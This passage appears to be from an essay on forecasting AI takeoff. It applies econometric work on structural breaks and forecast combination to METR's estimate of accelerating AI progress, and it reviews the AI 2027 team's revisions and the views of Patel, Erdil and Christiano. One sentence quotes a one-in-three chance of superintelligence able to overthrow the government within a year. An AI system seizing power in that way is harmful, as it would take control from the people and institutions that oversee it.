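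Nearly every takeoff model relies on constants estimated from a period when AI did little research, so checking for this doesn't help much in choosing between models. It is more useful for deciding which constants need a wide range. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration ranges from 7% to 18% per ECI point, depending on which plausible estimate of past algorithmic progress is used.

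The test on held-back data also has limits. When Epoch AI compared eight curves this way, it chose six months as its main forecasting horizon in advance, so it could not pick whichever horizon gave the neatest answer. It then dropped observations one at a time and kept any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves met this threshold. Epoch AI calls the procedure approximate, and six months is short for choosing between curves that diverge mainly in the second year.

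### Why a shift in the average does the most damage

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic forecasts fail, most fully in *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999). A forecast can fail because its model has the wrong form, badly estimated constants or constants that have changed. Clements and Hendry showed that most large, persistent failures come from shifts in the average around which a series moves. For a growth forecast, that average is the average growth rate.

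Anthropic's capability index provides an example. METR's chart, which 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes, has the index rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. Take a model in which the pace tends to return to its average:

next year's pace = 15 + 0.5 × (this year's pace − 15) + random error

If the true average rises from 15 to 29 and the pace rises with it, the model still subtracts half of the excess over 15 and forecasts 22. Its forecasts are 7 points too low every year until someone re-estimates the average. If instead the average stays at 15 but the share of a deviation that carries over to the next year rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the forecasts are too low when the pace is above 15 and too high when it is below. These errors roughly cancel, so a forecaster might not notice the change.

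Regression to the mean worked for forecasting China's growth because the world average stayed about the same. A semi-endogenous model similarly predicts that growth will return towards its balanced growth path. If AI labour has shifted that path, the model will keep wrongly predicting a slowdown.

Clements and Hendry recommend forecasts that adapt quickly. The simplest sets next year's pace equal to this year's. After a shift from 15 to 29, it is wrong by 14 points once and then right on average. It is also noisier, because it carries each year's random error into the next forecast. When nothing has changed and yearly errors are independent, its typical error is about 40% larger than that of a long-run average. It helps forecasters recover after a break but cannot predict one.

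### When old data still help

Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007) that discarding all the data from before a suspected break is often a mistake. Old data bias the estimate towards the old regime but also make it less noisy, so whether to use them depends on which effect is larger.

If a forecaster has four quarters of data since a break, and each quarter's figure for the yearly pace has a typical error of 12 points, the average of the four has a typical error of 6 points. The next table shows the effect of adding the four quarters before the break.

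| True change in pace | Typical error, new data only | Typical error, old and new data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points a year | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 14 points a year | 6.0 | 8.2 |

Pooling equal amounts of old and new data gives a better estimate than the new data alone whenever the break is smaller than about 1.4 times the standard error of the new-data estimate. Here that limit is 8.5 points. Including the old data would therefore make the estimate worse if Anthropic's pace really rose by 14 points, but better if it rose by 4, as some of METR's alternative analyses would allow.

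The size of the break is itself uncertain, so Pesaran and Timmermann also considered averaging the forecasts from windows of different lengths, which avoids picking a single date.

### Averaging models

The case for averaging goes back to *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), by John Bates and Clive Granger. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the typical error by 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 5%. Takeoff models are closer to the second case, since most use the same capability scores and the same few estimates of research productivity.

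Averaging also helps when breaks are possible. Hendry and Clements pointed out in *Pooling of Forecasts* (2004) that a shift may bias different models in different directions, so their errors partly cancel. This works better for a fixed trend and a hyperbola, which will rarely both be too low, than for three versions of one feedback model, which could easily all be too low.

When combining takeoff models, it is better to average the probabilities they give to different outcomes than to average their point forecasts. For example, METR's time horizon would grow about 100-fold over two years at its current pace, and about 22,000-fold if that pace doubled each year. With 90% of the weight on the slower curve, the average forecast is about 2,300-fold, which neither curve predicts. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a 90% chance of about 100-fold growth and a 10% chance of about 22,000-fold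 growth.

Weighting models only by past fit is also dangerous. Anthropic's scores followed a straight line until late 2025, so this method would have given nearly all the weight to the straight-line model just before it failed. A forecaster can guard against this by keeping a minimum weight on any model with a plausible mechanism, even one that has so far fit no better than its rivals.

### What a speed-up of 1.9 can establish

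How much a forecaster should update on METR's main estimate of a 1.9-fold increase in pace depends on the estimate's error. On a logarithmic scale, 1.9 is 0.64, no change is 0 and a doubling is 0.69. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.16 on that scale, which puts the estimate four standard errors from no change and a third of a standard error from a doubling. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate would be about 3,000 times less likely if the pace had not changed than if it had doubled.

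But METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If that range covers a little under 90% of what reasonable analysts might find, the total error is about 0.35 and the factor of 3,000 falls to about 5.

| Chance of a doubling beforehand | After the estimate, error 0.16 | After the estimate, error 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 5% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 37% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 84% |

The table includes only two possibilities, no change and a doubling, so it exaggerates how clear the choice is. It also leaves out the redacted evidence, which influenced METR's staff more than the index did. Someone who trusts their judgement can reasonably go further than the last column. The public numbers alone are moderate evidence of a doubling, far short of the near-certainty that the statistical interval implies.

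### Two forecasts from the same year of data

Whether the pace has doubled once or is still rising matters more for the future, but we can't tell which from the past year. If it doubled once, the index's pace rose from 15 points a year to 29 in October 2025 and stays there, as nostalgebraist's account of late reasoning training would predict. If the acceleration is compounding, the pace might have stepped up to 20 for other reasons and then doubled over the year, reaching 40 by October 2026.

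Both histories give a total gain of 29 points, and they are never more than 2.5 points apart during the year, which is hardly more than the scatter of a single model's score. A third possibility is that a new method's gains have run out and the pace now returns to 15.

| Months after October 2026 | Pace returns to 15 | Pace stays at 29 | Pace keeps doubling each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
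| 6 | 8 | 15 | 24 |
| 9 | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| 12 | 15 | 29 | 58 |

By April 2027 the last two columns differ by more than 9 points. If the comparison has a typical error of 4 points, a gain of 24 points would favour compounding by about 17 to 1.

The current pace is uncertain, however. Under METR's interval, a steady pace could be between 22 and 42 points a year, and the compounding forecast widens in the same proportion, to between 45 and 84. A gain of 43 would therefore not show whether progress was steady or compounding unless the pace also rose visibly within the year. A gain of 58 would not by itself prove that AI was the cause, since a much larger training run could also produce that gain.

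### How recent forecasts have done

The best-known forecast is the scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set out in *AI 2027*. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for its main events, but their median dates were somewhat later, so scoring the scenario as a firm prediction would be unfair.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the first year of the scenario they had co-written and found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of its pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Progress varied widely between measures. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly beat the scenario's $18 billion. Averaging individual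 predictions instead of categories also raises the overall figure, to 75% or 84% on the original data.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its one-year takeoff in AI capabilities would have stretched from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in staff and training compute to slow, and moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February 2026, AI's contribution to software research was among the measures behind the scenario. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had used METR's estimates to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that this contribution was a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of the scenario.

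Their newer model did not predict this. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Even the most aggressive version of that forecast gave a 1.7-fold speed-up by November less than a 4% chance.

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was also too low. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, Greenblatt extended METR's trend to a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November 2026 figure was about 40 hours, though the set of tasks had changed. The gap is about 1.3 doublings, or five months of progress at the current rate.

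Greenblatt also sketched what 2026 would look like if Anthropic were right to expect AI matching Nobel Prize winners by early 2027. By September, AI at Anthropic would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months. For comparison, Greenblatt suggested halving the horizon METR measured, because a company's own tasks are harder than benchmark tasks. That gives about 20 hours. Progress in 2026 was therefore faster than the trend but far slower than Anthropic's prediction required. Greenblatt gave that prediction a 6% chance and expects it to be clearly false by mid-2027.

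According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. That is below METR's central figures, but METR said that 1.3 would not have surprised it, so the forecast could still turn out to be right. If we take 1.22 as the middle of Greenblatt's range, METR's measurement favours a doubling over the forecast by 44 to 1 with the narrow error, but by only about 2 to 1 with the wide one.

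*AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025, and the more cautious forecasts that followed appear to underestimate it in 2026. Clements and Hendry describe this pattern, in which forecasters correct towards the recent average just before the average changes.

### How the AI 2027 team changed its forecast

The team's revisions show how much its forecasts depend on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. New data had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he had also lowered the horizon needed for full automation, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

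The November revision was larger. All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Several methods gave similar dates.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
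|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of work that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use Anthropic's reports about itself or METR's study of Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If those sources overstate AI's effect, most of the dates are too early.

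The last method updates a model's constants after a break without discarding the model. The AI Futures Model runs many simulated histories with different constants. Lifland and colleagues kept the runs that matched the new estimate and looked at what happened next in them. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later, because the pace was then rising less steeply than in most of the runs they had kept.

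This kind of filtering comes close to treating METR's estimate as exact. Suppose the August forecast had a median speed-up of 1.2 and gave a 4% chance to 1.7 or more. Combining it with a measurement of 1.7 gives a best estimate of about 1.3 if the measurement's error is 0.35, and about 1.5 if the error is 0.16. One could argue that a forecast that gave the measured result such a low probability is probably wrong in some way and deserves little weight. That is a fair reason to rely on the new data, but also a reason to doubt dates that come from the same model.

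Mowshowitz was much less surprised. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. On this view, anyone who had to drastically revise a forecast in November had misread the earlier evidence.

### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel also changed position in November. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

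Part of the reason is evidence from the companies. Besides METR's assessment, Patel cites OpenAI's report that the tenth of its researchers who use coding agents most went from spending about $1,000 a day on them at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The increase shows how quickly researchers are adopting AI, but spending is an input and only weak evidence of what they get for it.

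The larger reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking deep new questions. But AI companies mainly want methods that work, and recent progress in AI has needed little new theory. The ability to work through well-defined problems should therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

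This is a good argument that AI could soon do most of the thinking in AI research. It is weaker on how fast research would then go. A computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new training method may need an expensive run on scarce chips. A forecaster can therefore learn little from success in mathematics about whether labour can substitute for experiments, or about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

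Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts more weight on those unknowns. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. Erdil traces the disagreement to the assumption that better AI can keep finding large improvements with a fixed stock of chips and data. To compress ten years of progress into six months, the feedback loop would have to continue over many orders of magnitude before fading, and Erdil does not think the evidence supports high confidence in that.

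The view of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, falls in between. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of it, which is that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

Erdil's forecast has also become about five years earlier. In an April 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil expected the full automation of remote work around 2045, though this may not be quite the same milestone as in the previous forecast.

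Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil's predictions could easily come true whichever of them is right, so seeing them come true would do little to decide between the two views.

Erdil's numbers make most sense as a mixture of models. A 20% chance of a software explosion in a little over two years is about 10% a year. If an explosion would bring full automation, a 2040 median for automation implies only about 4% a year after that. The yearly chance falls because a software feedback loop strong enough to explode would probably do so early, so each year without an explosion reduces the weight on the model with that loop. For the same reason, Kokotajlo's forecast should move a long way towards Erdil's if 2028 ends without an explosion.
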